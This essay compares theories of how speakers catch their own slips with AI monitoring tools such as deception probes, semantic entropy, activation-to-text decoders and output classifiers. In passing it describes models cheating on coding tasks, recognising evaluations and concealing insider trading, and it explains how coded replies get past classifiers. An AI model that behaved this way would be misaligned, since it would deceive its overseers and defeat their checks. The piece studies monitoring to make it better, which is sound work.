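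Forward models work for pronunciation because sounds and movements are different things, so a speaker can have the right sound in memory and still make the wrong movement. It is harder to see how they would work for word choice. To catch "dog" in place of "cat" by comparison, the speaker would need a second copy of "cat" to compare it with, and it is unclear why she wouldn't have said "cat" if the word was already available.

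In an early proposal by John Laver, each stage of speech production had its own small monitor with access to the correct target. Nozari calls the problem with this *duplicate representations*. She knows of no evidence that people have two sets of lemmas or sentence frames, one for speaking and one for perceiving. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod nevertheless extended forward models to every level of language. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that a forward model's prediction has to be sketchy, or it will take as long to make as the utterance. But a sketch that leaves out voicing can't reveal a voicing error, and a complete prediction would mean producing the sentence twice for no obvious reason.

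The objection is strong against the idea that speakers hold a complete second answer in reserve, but it doesn't rule out comparison altogether. The right word may have been available but less active than the wrong one when the speaker chose. Nozari describes a monitor that checks the same words twice. If "cat" is more active at the first check and "dog" at the second, the reversal is a sign that something is wrong, even though the speaker has only one copy of each word.

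### Close competition as a warning

Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz took this idea further in 2011 with a monitor that does not need the correct answer. It measures *conflict*, or how closely two candidates compete. Nozari compares it to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire by measuring smoke.

Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, describes how the conflict-based account works, although he rejects it. A picture of a cat activates features such as "feline", "meows" and "animal". These activate the word "cat", and also "dog", which shares some of those features. After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word and measures the gap in activation between it and the runner-up. After eight more, it selects the most active sounds and measures the gap between them and their runners-up. A smaller gap means higher conflict, and if conflict passes a criterion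 at either stage, the monitor treats the response as an error.

Suppose the monitor raises a flag when the gap between the activations of "cat" and "dog" is below 0.10. If "cat" is at 0.80 and "dog" at 0.15, the gap is 0.65 and the monitor raises no flag. If "cat" is at 0.45 and "dog" at 0.42, the gap is 0.03 and the monitor flags the word. But "cat" is still ahead, so the speaker says the right word and the flag is a false alarm. Even so, the monitor has detected that an error was likely, because a little more noise would have put "dog" ahead.

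Some researchers measure conflict by multiplying the two activations instead of subtracting one from the other. Nozari shows that this can give the same score to pairs with very different levels of conflict. For example, 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.9 both equal 0.09, although the activations are equal in the first pair and far apart in the second. She argues that a brain-imaging result by Boris Burle and colleagues, often cited against conflict monitoring, depends partly on this measure.

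The idea comes from button-pressing tasks. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The neural basis of error detection*, simulated such tasks and found that conflict just after a response was a reliable sign of an error. This makes sense if the right response keeps gaining strength after the wrong one has been selected. In the speech simulations, conflict was typically much higher when the model made an error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that one criterion would catch about half of the errors while flagging fewer than 1% of the correct words.

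As with rare harmful replies, though, false alarms could easily outnumber hits. At one slip per thousand words, this criterion would catch 50 errors in 100,000 words, while a false-alarm rate of a full 1% would add 999 false alarms. For hits to outnumber false alarms, the rate would have to be below about 0.05%. False alarms are a serious problem if every flag makes the speaker stop, but they matter much less if a flag only delays her choice until one word becomes the stronger candidate, which is one use Nozari proposes for the signal.

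The simulation shows that a useful signal would be available in a system of this kind. *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production* (Acheson and Hagoort, 2014) investigated whether people use such a signal by recording brain activity in 48 Dutch speakers. In one task they read nonsense tongue twisters such as "kag yeef yag keef" aloud at speed. In the other they pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed while other arrows pointed the opposite way. Errors in both tasks produced the *error-related negativity*, an electrical signal that appears within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. If a single conflict monitor served both tasks, people with a large signal in one might be expected to have a large signal in the other, but they did not reliably do so.

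Nozari and Novick reply that the size of the signal also depends on how well a person has mastered each task, so there is no reason to expect a correlation. This is reasonable, but it makes the idea of a shared monitor harder to test. Steinhauser, Maier and Hübner (2008) ran a sharper comparison in *Modeling Behavioral Measures of Error Detection in Choice Tasks*. They built conflict monitoring and a rival account into the same simulated network and derived different predictions about how error detection changes when people become more or less cautious. The results of an experiment with arrows favoured the rival account, on which people detect an error because they have already begun to correct it internally.

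### Roelofs and Nozari on the inner loop

Both sides agree that speakers can use comprehension to check what they say aloud, but they disagree about whether comprehension also serves the internal channel. Ardi Roelofs, who worked with Levelt on the later form of the theory, argues that it does. In his model, the speaker's planned sounds activate the corresponding sounds in her comprehension system, and simple rules compare production with comprehension. One rule tests whether the word she recognises matches the concept she selected, and another tests whether the sounds she recognises match the word form she selected.

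Nozari objects that this is no longer a comprehension-based monitor, because Levelt's monitor was conscious and deliberate and these rules need not be. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, answers that a monitor is comprehension-based if it uses the comprehension system, consciously or not. He is right that the long dispute was mostly about whether monitoring uses that system, but agreeing on a definition doesn't show that people have such a monitor.

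Roelofs's version also partly avoids the problem of duplicate representations, since it checks a word against a concept, not against a second copy of the word. Nozari's objection to the route that activation takes is stronger. In Roelofs's model, activation has to pass from the word to its planned sounds, on to the perceived sounds and back to the word, and feedback inside the production system would be quicker. She also compares the rules to homunculi, agents in the head that do what the theory is supposed to explain. Roelofs replies that each rule is a simple operation, that simulations with spiking neurons have carried out such operations, and that his model already uses rules of this kind to select words.

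A second dispute concerns echoes, because a speaker who listens to both her plan and her voice receives every word twice, slightly apart. Roelofs cites an experiment by Linda Wheeldon and Levelt in which people silently translated a word and searched the translation for a given sound while counting aloud. They could do it, and counting did not change the pattern of their response times. Nozari points out that counting delayed their detection of the first sound by an average of 62 milliseconds, even though counting is very repetitive speech. Roelofs accepts that counting interfered but says the issue is whether people can listen to inner speech while talking. The experiment shows that they can when asked to search for a sound, but it is weak evidence that they do so in conversation.

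The evidence on awareness favours Nozari, at least against Levelt's original theory. In her group's typing experiments, people were unaware of 10–20% of the mistakes they had just corrected. The error-related negativity appeared for these mistakes as well as for the ones people noticed. Roelofs cites a meta-analysis in which the size of the signal could differ with awareness, but that doesn't contradict the finding that it appears without awareness. In his first paper he tied monitoring to "some degree of conscious awareness", but in his rejoinder he treats conscious processing as optional, so the typing results are no longer much of a problem for him.

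Roelofs has the stronger argument about how people adjust after conflict. In the arrow task, misleading arrows slow people down more after an easy trial than after a hard one. Nozari cites a study by Luis Jiménez and Amavia Méndez as support for the conflict account, in which repeated conflict should make people exert more control. But Roelofs quotes the study as reporting that people became less careful as easy trials accumulated and no more careful as hard trials accumulated.

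Nozari and Roelofs even disagree about what a brain-imaging study by Hanna Gauvin and colleagues found. Nozari writes that errors never increased activity in the superior temporal cortex, an area that processes speech sounds. Roelofs replies that the published results include significant increases as well as decreases. He adds that the pattern is hard to interpret without an explicit model of the task, so it gives little support to his own view either.

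Nozari's case also draws on evidence from people with aphasia. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) reports that their error detection tracked their skill in production, not their comprehension. She now thinks it is a mistake to ask which single model is right, because pronouncing a vowel and choosing between "resilience" and "resistance" pose different problems. This seems the most plausible position. Conflict is a well-specified signal for choosing among words or sounds, but a gap between two activations can't show that a sentence is ambiguous. The speaker has to understand the sentence to detect that.

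### Where AI monitors get their signals

Monitors that read text are the closest counterparts of comprehension. A CoT monitor or an output classifier interprets what the generator has written much as it would interpret anyone else's text. The resemblance is weaker in the standard they use, because a speaker compares her words with her own intention, while a developer can give a CoT monitor a separate policy, such as a rule against deceiving users.

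An AI agent could also use something like a forward model. Before running a command, it could predict the result, such as the deletion of three temporary files, and then stop if the log shows 300 deletions. This would catch many accidents, but not those where the prediction and the command share the same error. For example, if the agent is wrong about which folder it is in, the result may still match its prediction.

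Duplicate representations are less of a puzzle in AI systems, because a developer can run a second model. When designing a system, it is still useful to consider Nozari's question of why a monitor that has the right answer shouldn't do the task itself. Sometimes checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, tests can expose a faulty program without containing a correct one. A generator may also be able to produce the right answer but produce something else, as when a model cheats on a coding task it could solve. Speech errors have no real counterpart to this, because a slip is by definition unintended.

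Like a conflict monitor, activation probes take their evidence from the production process. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they judged it too weak for a robust defence. Developers can also combine probes with text classifiers.

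Conflict is a general sign of trouble, so the conflict monitor needs no examples of errors, whereas the probe depends on labels. Researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as deception and find cases of it. The probe therefore uses the generator's internal state but classifies it by the researchers' standard.

Measures of uncertainty are much closer to conflict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program can compare the top two in the same way as "cat" and "dog". But close competition between "sofa" and "couch" doesn't suggest an error, because either will do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by asking a model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. They then computed the entropy of the groups,

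H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of France consist of five that read "Paris", four that read "It's Paris" and one that reads "Lyon". Counted by wording, the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. Counted by meaning, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and it falls to 0.33. Most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

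Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, this method scored a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. Uncertainty therefore helps detect errors in language models, but it is far from dependable.

### Turning activations into text

A newer method converts the internal signals of production into text that a monitor can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first describes an activation in writing, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction will be poor, so training favours descriptions that carry information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural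 Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the motive: earlier tools for studying activations produce complex results that have to be interpreted.

The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems used to test models, the decoded descriptions described Claude as being in an evaluation on 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is a serious problem for anyone relying on the test. A conflict monitor could miss this, because recognising a test correctly needn't involve close competition, but a reader who knows why test awareness matters can pick it out of a description.

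The method's descriptions can help reconstruct an activation and still contain false statements, because training checks the reconstructed numbers and not whether each sentence is true. The same blog post warns of false claims in the descriptions and notes that they vary with the layer researchers decode. It recommends confirming repeated themes by other means before treating them as findings.

Anthropic presents plain-language descriptions of a model's inner workings as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. Since some of these descriptions are false, they seem better suited to helping a developer choose what to investigate than to being the only basis for accepting or rejecting an output.

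### Confident errors

If conflict is the error signal, the monitor should miss errors that occur without conflict. In the example of the cat picture, if "dog" has an activation of 0.80 and "cat" 0.15, the speaker says "dog". The gap is 0.65, the same as when she correctly said "cat", so the monitor does not detect the error. The half of the errors that the criterion missed in the simulation must have been like this to some degree, with the winning word far enough ahead to pass.

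The signal can also fail in the opposite way. Nozari and Novick explain that in an inexperienced or damaged production system, conflict is high for both right and wrong words. Suppose the gap averages 0.60 for right words and 0.08 for wrong ones in a fluent speaker, but 0.12 and 0.08 in someone learning a language. A criterion of 0.10 would separate the fluent speaker's errors well, but it would also flag a large share of the learner's right words. The level of conflict therefore matters less than how much it differs between right and wrong responses.

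Language models should show both failures. When a question is too hard for a model, its answers may vary so much that uncertainty no longer separates the right ones from the wrong ones. And if it wrongly answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It does not cover errors a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. The first prediction therefore holds for uncertainty measures almost by construction.

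Uncertainty is a limited safety signal because a model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks may do so every time, with no honest alternative close to being chosen. Some misbehaviour might begin with close competition, for instance between following an instruction and taking a shortcut that breaks it. But training that makes the model take the shortcut more reliably would also reduce its uncertainty, so uncertainty would become a weaker signal as the behaviour became established. This is an inference from the conflict account, and researchers could test it by measuring uncertainty repeatedly while a model learns to cheat. To detect an established habit, they need other evidence, such as failed tests or a chain of thought that describes the cheating.

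### Bad intentions

The perceptual loop depends on the speaker's intention, not her uncertainty, so she can use it to catch a confident slip. Suppose she was at a bar last night and wants her employer to believe that she was at home. She begins, "I was at the b-", stops and says "at home". By the theory's standard, she has detected an error and repaired it successfully, even though the word she cut off was the true one.

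In reply to a different objection, Roelofs writes that speakers may try to hide or misrepresent information, and that they do so by holding a goal in working memory. He describes monitoring as serving the speaker's wider purpose in communicating. If that purpose is to deceive, better monitoring will help the speaker deceive more effectively.

People sometimes reject their own intentions, as when they hold back a cruel remark or decide not to lie. Levelt's theory partly allows for this, because his speakers check whether an utterance suits the context as well as whether it matches the intended message. But speakers judge for themselves what suits the context, so a practised liar who considers the lie appropriate will find nothing to correct. Psycholinguists did not design their theories of speech errors to explain why people have moral doubts about what they intend to say.

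The same reasoning applies to an AI model that reviews its own work. If the model checks its output against what it set out to do, it can catch a wrong file name or a missing step, but not a harmful aim, because the output matches the aim. Checking against the user's request has the same limit, since the request itself may be harmful. A convincing version of the email asking staff to confirm their passwords would pass that check because it is what the user asked for, even though a thief could use it to steal the passwords.

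The comparison with speech is weakest here. A separate monitor can judge the generator's output by a standard that comes from outside the generator, an advantage that no account of inner speech would suggest. A developer can tell a CoT monitor to look for attempts to steal passwords, whatever the generator or the user intends. Researchers can train a probe on examples of deception without asking whether the model would classify its deception as a mistake.

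An outside standard also has gaps, because somebody has to write the policy or choose the examples. The deception probe learned from examples of instructed dishonesty and simple role play, yet it also detected concealed insider trading. This shows that such a standard can extend beyond its original examples, but not that it would extend to an aim nobody thought to label.

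## How strict the check is and which errors it hides

Besides a signal and a standard, a monitor needs a criterion, the level of suspicion at which it intervenes. A strict monitor has a low criterion, so it stops more errors but also more correct output. Speakers seem to be stricter about some errors than about others, and listeners never hear the errors that speakers stop in time. The errors people say aloud are therefore an unreliable guide to the errors they make while planning speech. Similarly, the replies that get past an AI model's filters are an unreliable guide to the errors the model generates.

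### Provoking slips, taboo and otherwise

Much of the evidence comes from the SLIP task (Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition), which Bernard Baars and Michael Motley introduced in 1974 to make people swap the first sounds of two words. *Self-monitoring and feedback* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2008) traces the idea to a trick question. If you ask someone to say "poke" many times and then ask what the white of an egg is called, they may well answer "yolk".

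In the task, a participant silently reads pairs of words shown on a screen about a second apart, such as "dove ball", "deer back" and "dark bone". After "barn door", a prompt tells her to say the last pair aloud. The earlier pairs have prepared her for a "d" followed by a "b", so she occasionally says "darn bore". Even with this preparation, people made complete swaps like this one on only 0.8% to 8.2% of trials in the experiments that Nooteboom and Quené surveyed.

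In studies from 1981 and 1982, Motley, Carl Camden and Baars used the task to test whether people hold back embarrassing slips. They compared pairs like "tool kits", which can turn into "cool tits", with pairs like "tool carts", which can only turn into something harmless. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that participants made fewer slips when the result would be taboo. Participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher on the taboo trials even when they made no slip. The usual interpretation is that they formed the taboo phrase in inner speech and removed it before speaking, which psycholinguists call covert editing.

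The skin response is good evidence that the taboo phrase affected people who never said it, but weaker evidence that they had fully planned to say it, because just noticing what "tool kits" could become might also raise their arousal.

Later researchers looked for signs of editing in the brain. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe an imaging study in which taboo trials produced more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that probably helps people stop an action. In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms* (2020), Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues gave 32 students a German version of the task. The students swapped sounds on 0.91% of neutral trials and 0.43% of taboo trials (roughly 44 and 21 slips). Scalp electrodes also recorded a larger negative signal at the front of the head on taboo trials, 600 to 800 milliseconds after the word pair appeared. The researchers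 interpret this as a sign of greater conflict between the two speech plans. However, they chose the time window by looking at the recordings, and the overall difference between taboo and neutral trials was not significant (p = 0.094).

The reduction in taboo slips has replicated better than the brain signal. In *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024) tested 19 people with Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, and 23 people without it. Both groups made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, about 16 against 64 in total. Brain activity differed between taboo and neutral trials only in the people with Tourette syndrome, so the researchers did not reproduce the earlier brain findings in the comparison group. The study provides little evidence about involuntary swearing, the symptom most people associate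 with Tourette syndrome, because only three of the 19 patients had ever had it.

Other studies did not find fewer taboo slips. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment by Els Severens and colleagues in which people made more taboo slips than neutral ones. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 French speakers, who made 37 slips in total, with no significant difference between taboo and neutral slips. This last result is weak evidence against editing, because a study with 37 slips would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect even if editing had halved the number of taboo slips. Taboo words may also attract attention and so become more active, which would give stricter editing more slips to remove. People could then make either more or fewer taboo slips than neutral ones.

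If people do stop more taboo slips, they may have a lower criterion for stopping taboo words, or they may find those errors easier to recognise. A lower criterion should also make people hesitate over correct words. Consistent with this, Robert and colleagues found that both groups started their correct answers later on taboo trials, though a distracting thought could cause the same delay.

People don't seem able to monitor their speech as strictly as they like. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that speakers correct about the same share of errors in experiments as in everyday speech, although one might expect them to be more careful in a laboratory.

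### Why slips tend to be real words

A similar question about editing arises for lexical bias, the tendency of slips to form real words. In the SLIP task, people turn "barn door" into "darn bore" more often than "bad game" into the nonsense "gad bame".

Baars, Motley and Donald MacKay suggested in 1975 that an editor causes the bias. Before a speaker says what she has planned, the editor in effect tests whether each item is a word. It rejects "bame" but lets "bore" through, so listeners hear more slips like "bore", even if speakers plan both kinds equally often. Levelt adopted this explanation in his perceptual loop theory.

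Gary Dell and others proposed that the bias arises during production. In their account, activation flows from words to sounds and back again. If the sounds of "bore" become active by mistake, they activate the word "bore", which strengthens those sounds. The sounds of "bame" get no such support because "bame" is not a word. The speaker would then plan more word slips than non-word slips before any monitor checked them.

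The two explanations are compatible, since feedback could shape the plan and an editor could then filter it. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing the mix of items in the task. Baars and colleagues found lexical bias when the task mixed real words with nonsense, but not when every item was nonsense. This could be because an editor stops checking whether the planned output is a real word when that check is no longer useful. Feedback alone does not easily explain the difference, because activation should flow automatically whatever else is on the list.

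Robert Hartsuiker, Martin Corley and Heike Martensen repeated the comparison in 2005 and found that people made fewer word slips in the nonsense context than in the mixed one, while non-word slips did not increase. Baars and colleagues believed that the editor removes non-words in the mixed context, so non-word slips should have been more common in the nonsense context. If people made ten word slips and five non-word slips in the mixed context, for example, that account would predict ten of each in the nonsense context, while the 2005 pattern would be five of each. Hartsuiker and colleagues concluded that feedback produces lexical bias to begin with, and that an adaptable monitor removes real words when they would be out of place.

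Some of these slips may instead be mistakes in reading. In *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen describe an experiment in which people read nonsense such as "pood gath" aloud at speed and sometimes said "good path". Someone who misread the screen would say the same thing without making any error in planning her speech. Early results from a follow-up that replaced naming with a quick verification task suggested that people often misread such items. Listeners may add their own bias, because they tend to hear an unclear sound as part of a real word.

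### What an editor removes from the record

Nooteboom and Quené looked for evidence of editing in slips that people started and then broke off, as in "g… bad game". Like Levelt's "v- horizontal", these interruptions probably come from the internal channel. The following counts are pooled from eight published experiments.

| | Word slips | Non-word slips |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 234 | 132 |
| Interrupted | 172 | 177 |
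| Total | 406 | 309 |

Completed slips formed words 1.8 times as often as non-words, but the ratio was only 1.3 when interrupted slips were included. People broke off 57% of the non-word slips and 42% of the word slips, so the monitor seems to account for part of the lexical bias. The bias that remains suggests that feedback contributes too. Both ratios leave out any slip that a speaker replaced with the right words before making a sound, because the experimenter would count that as a correct answer.

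A simple example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose that speakers plan 100 word slips and 100 non-word slips, and an editor stops 20% of the word slips and 60% of the non-word slips. Listeners then hear 80 word slips and 40 non-word slips. It looks as if speakers are twice as likely to plan a word slip, although they planned equal numbers. In general,

heard ratio = planned ratio × (1 − share of word slips stopped) / (1 − share of non-word slips stopped).

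Here the ratio of word slips to non-word slips is 1 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. But speakers would leave the same record of 80 word slips and 40 non-word slips if they planned 160 and 80 and stopped half of each, or if they planned 80 and 40 and had no editor. The two counts on the left of the equation can't determine the four unknowns on the right, so researchers turn to interruptions, response times and skin conductance.

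The effects of editing also seem to vary with the situation. Nooteboom and Quené ran two SLIP experiments with 102 people each. In one, participants had to answer before a loud buzzer and correct any mistake at once. When the swapped sounds were dissimilar, they broke off 40 non-word slips and 20 word slips. In the other, with no buzzer and no instruction to correct mistakes, the corresponding figures were 9 and 16. The researchers suggest that the test for real words affects early interruptions when people are in a hurry and a later stage when they are relaxed. The numbers are small, and the explanation came partly from patterns in earlier experiments, but the reversal is a reason not to treat any one stopping rate as fixed.

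Editing a slip can also produce a different error. In the relaxed experiment, people sometimes said "gas bait" for "bad game", borrowing words they had recently read. They made more than 60 errors of this kind when earlier pairs had prepared them to swap the sounds, and only three when they had not. These answers took an average of 675 milliseconds to start, compared with 597 for completed swaps. The researchers infer that many of these speakers had planned "gad bame", rejected it and replaced it with another error. A listener who heard "gas bait" would have no reason to suspect the earlier error.

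Nooteboom and Quené think the monitor mostly compares the planned form with the intended one, which is still active. They don't think speakers rely mainly on a test for real words, because their participants also caught many slips that formed real words, even though the task gave them no meaningful sentence to check against. They think a slip is only somewhat easier to catch when it is a non-word.

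### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

A system with an output classifier blocks any reply whose score reaches the criterion, a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose a criterion of 70 out of 100 blocks 90% of harmful replies and 0.38% of sound ones. Raising it to 85 might block only 0.05% of sound replies, but also only 60% of harmful ones. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful replies from sound ones.

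The best criterion depends on how bad each mistake is. If letting a harmful reply through is 99 times as bad as blocking a sound one, the developer should block any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, since

1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

The same reasoning would justify stricter checking for taboo words if saying one in front of an experimenter would embarrass the speaker much more than a short pause. It could also justify a monitor whose flags are mostly wrong, if the errors it catches would do serious enough harm.

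Just how many flags are wrong depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.38% of real traffic, while a newer version flagged 0.05%. To see what such rates would mean for a reviewer, suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. The share of flags that are correct is

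(hit rate × share harmful) / (hit rate × share harmful + false-alarm rate × share sound).

A million exchanges would then include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would catch 90 of them. The table uses refusal rates as false-alarm rates, including the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the last-generation system in their comparison.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
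|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2% |
| 0.073% | 90 | about 730 | 11% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, a reviewer would find one harmful exchange in every 43 flags, and at 0.05%, about one in every seven. The improvement is much smaller if the correct starting rate is 0.073%. The published rates also include correct refusals, so they slightly overstate the false-alarm rates. If the monitor flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, 90 of its 500 flags, or 18%, would be correct.

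The assumed frequency of harm makes a bigger difference. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, 64% of the same monitor's flags would be correct at the 0.05% rate. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that most refusals are justified, and a developer can't use the share of correct flags to compare monitors used with different groups of users.

The example also assumes that the newer system catches as many harmful exchanges as the older one. If a developer had lowered the false-alarm rate just by raising the criterion, the hit rate would have fallen. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence against this. Testers they asked to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older system, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the newer one. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so the difference suggests a better classifier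 but could partly be luck. To compare classifiers more directly, the researchers often set each one's criterion so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations, then counted the attacks it missed.

### What filtered replies reveal about a model

The slip example also applies to an AI model behind an output classifier. Suppose a model writes 500 harmful replies in plain language and 500 in coded language, and the classifier stops 95% of the plain ones and 40% of the coded ones. Users receive 25 plain replies and 300 coded ones. Someone who studied only those replies would conclude that the model nearly always disguises harmful content.

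A similar gap has occurred in practice. In tests of the older safeguards, attackers got models to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles. A classifier that read only the reply could miss the harm, because the reply made sense only alongside the request. Disguised replies will tend to make up a larger share of the replies that pass such a filter than of all the replies the model produces.

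The total number of harmful replies that users see can also mislead. One model might write 100 harmful replies per million exchanges behind a classifier that stops 90% of them, and another might write 1,000 behind a classifier that stops 99%. Users of either model would see ten per million. Based on human speech, we would predict that clean visible output is weak evidence of what a generator attempts, and for a filtered model this is partly a matter of arithmetic. How large the effect is in practice depends on how much of the apparent safety comes from the filter.

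Most of a system's resistance to determined attacks may come from the classifier that guards the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models, and argued that the difference between the models mattered little because earlier research had found the classifier to be the main determinant of how well the system resists attack. If so, a low number of successful attacks is mostly evidence about the classifier. The researchers also tested an activation probe on attacks it had not seen in training, and about 1.4% succeeded. A reader who saw only the released text could not tell whether, in the other cases, the model had refused or had started a harmful answer that the system cut off.

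In ordinary use, the filter may matter much less, because most people don't ask for help with weapons and a model may refuse many of those who do. Clean output would then reflect the requests and the model's refusals as well as the filter. A blocked reply is evidence only that the model began to comply with a harmful request or that the classifier made a mistake.

An AI developer has an advantage over researchers who study speech, because the system can keep a copy of whatever it blocks. It can also score real traffic without blocking anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues did this with the newer safeguards for a month, from December 2025. The first check, which uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic on for closer examination, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the first check would pass on about 55,000 and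 the system would have refused 500. None of this would be visible in the released replies. But the developers deliberately set the first check to flag far too much, so the 55,000 are not a useful count of near misses, and the flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the 500 were harmful.

Logs of blocked replies are also incomplete when a classifier cuts a reply off partway, because they contain only the beginning. Nooteboom and Quené had the same difficulty with "g… bad game". They assumed that the "g" was the start of "gad bame" and gave good reasons, but acknowledged that they had no proof. A developer, however, can get the full reply by letting the model finish it in a closed test, where it can't reach a user.

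Harmful replies that the classifier scores as safe are a harder problem, because they don't appear in a log of blocked replies. In the example with one harmful exchange in 10,000 and a 90% hit rate, ten harmful replies per million get through. Reviewers who read released replies at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. Starting with replies that scored just below the criterion would be more efficient, but only if the harmful ones scored close to it. For harmful replies that scored far below it, reviewers would need a different monitor, or planted examples already known to be harmful.

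Developers could test the prediction from speech more directly when they replace one model with another but keep the same classifier and criterion. In a closed test, they would send both models the same requests, let every reply finish, and have reviewers judge both the full set of replies and the subset the classifier would have released. If the released replies looked equally clean but the full sets differed greatly, the classifier would have hidden a real change in the generator.

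## Stopping an error in time and putting it right

A monitor can hide an error only if it acts before anyone hears or sees it. Speakers often stop partway through a wrong word, and when they stop is evidence of when they noticed the error.

### How quickly speakers break off

Psycholinguists measure the *error-to-cutoff time*, which runs from the start of an error to when the speaker stops. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report estimates that a speaker needs 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear an error, recognise it and halt. One source is the computer model in Hartsuiker and Kolk's *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001), which turns Levelt's perceptual loop theory into timed steps. Nooteboom and Quené's *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* lists the steps' durations.

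| Step | Checking by ear | Checking the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the word | 50 ms | none |
| Recognising it | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Comparing it with the target | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Halting speech | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 350 ms | 300 ms |

Checking the plan helps mainly because the speaker can start the check before she talks, as leaving out the hearing step saves little time. In the model, she stops about 200 milliseconds after the error begins. The check takes 300 milliseconds, so she must have started it about 100 milliseconds before the error.

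Many interruptions come too early for the speaker to have caught the error by hearing it. In 2017 Nooteboom and Quené published two SLIP experiments with 106 and 124 Dutch speakers, who did half of the task while noise masked their voices. The times from the start of an error to the interruption formed two clusters, one peaking at around 140 milliseconds and the other about 500 milliseconds later. At five syllables a second, a speaker who stops after 140 milliseconds has said less than one syllable of the error, and one who stops after 640 milliseconds has said about three.

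The two clusters look like Levelt's internal and external channels, but speakers probably weren't relying on hearing for the late detections, because noise did not reduce them in these experiments. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that speakers feel these errors in their mouths instead. That is hard to reconcile with Lackner and Tuller's finding that speakers missed voicing errors under noise, unless the two studies provoked different kinds of error. Saying "b" for "g", as in "bood geer", moves the closure from the back of the mouth to the lips, which is easy to feel.

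The division between early and late detection is also statistical. Nooteboom and Quené reanalysed the recordings with more types of error in *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, and found that the boundary fell at 432 milliseconds and the two clusters overlapped. A speaker who stopped after 400 milliseconds would count as having detected the error internally, although she had just enough time to hear it. Only interruptions well below 350 milliseconds are strong evidence of an internal check.

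Hartsuiker and Kolk ran their model with and without an internal channel to test whether it was needed. With the channel, the model reproduced the measured times from error to cutoff, and the shorter times when people talk faster, but without it the model stopped much later than people do. These results support an internal check, but they don't show that the check uses comprehension, because any process that detected an error in 150 milliseconds would fit equally well. The model's two channels are also only about 200 milliseconds apart, less than half the gap that Nooteboom and Quené found.

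Recordings of brain activity can show when monitoring might begin even if the speaker never stops. In *A robust temporal map of speech monitoring from planning to articulation*, Dorokhova, Morillon and colleagues ran two similar experiments in which people spoke under time pressure while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). On correct utterances, the signal early in planning varied with whether the competing response was a real word. Later, as speakers prepared their movements, it varied with how strongly the competing movements conflicted. Neither effect lasted into articulation. The signal also differed between errors and correct utterances, during both motor preparation and articulation.

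The researchers conclude that monitoring during speech mostly starts when monitoring before speech has failed. This would make late detection a fallback rather than a routine second check of every word. But the brain activity that accompanies an error could come from whatever caused the error as well as from detecting it.

### Stopping at once or talking on

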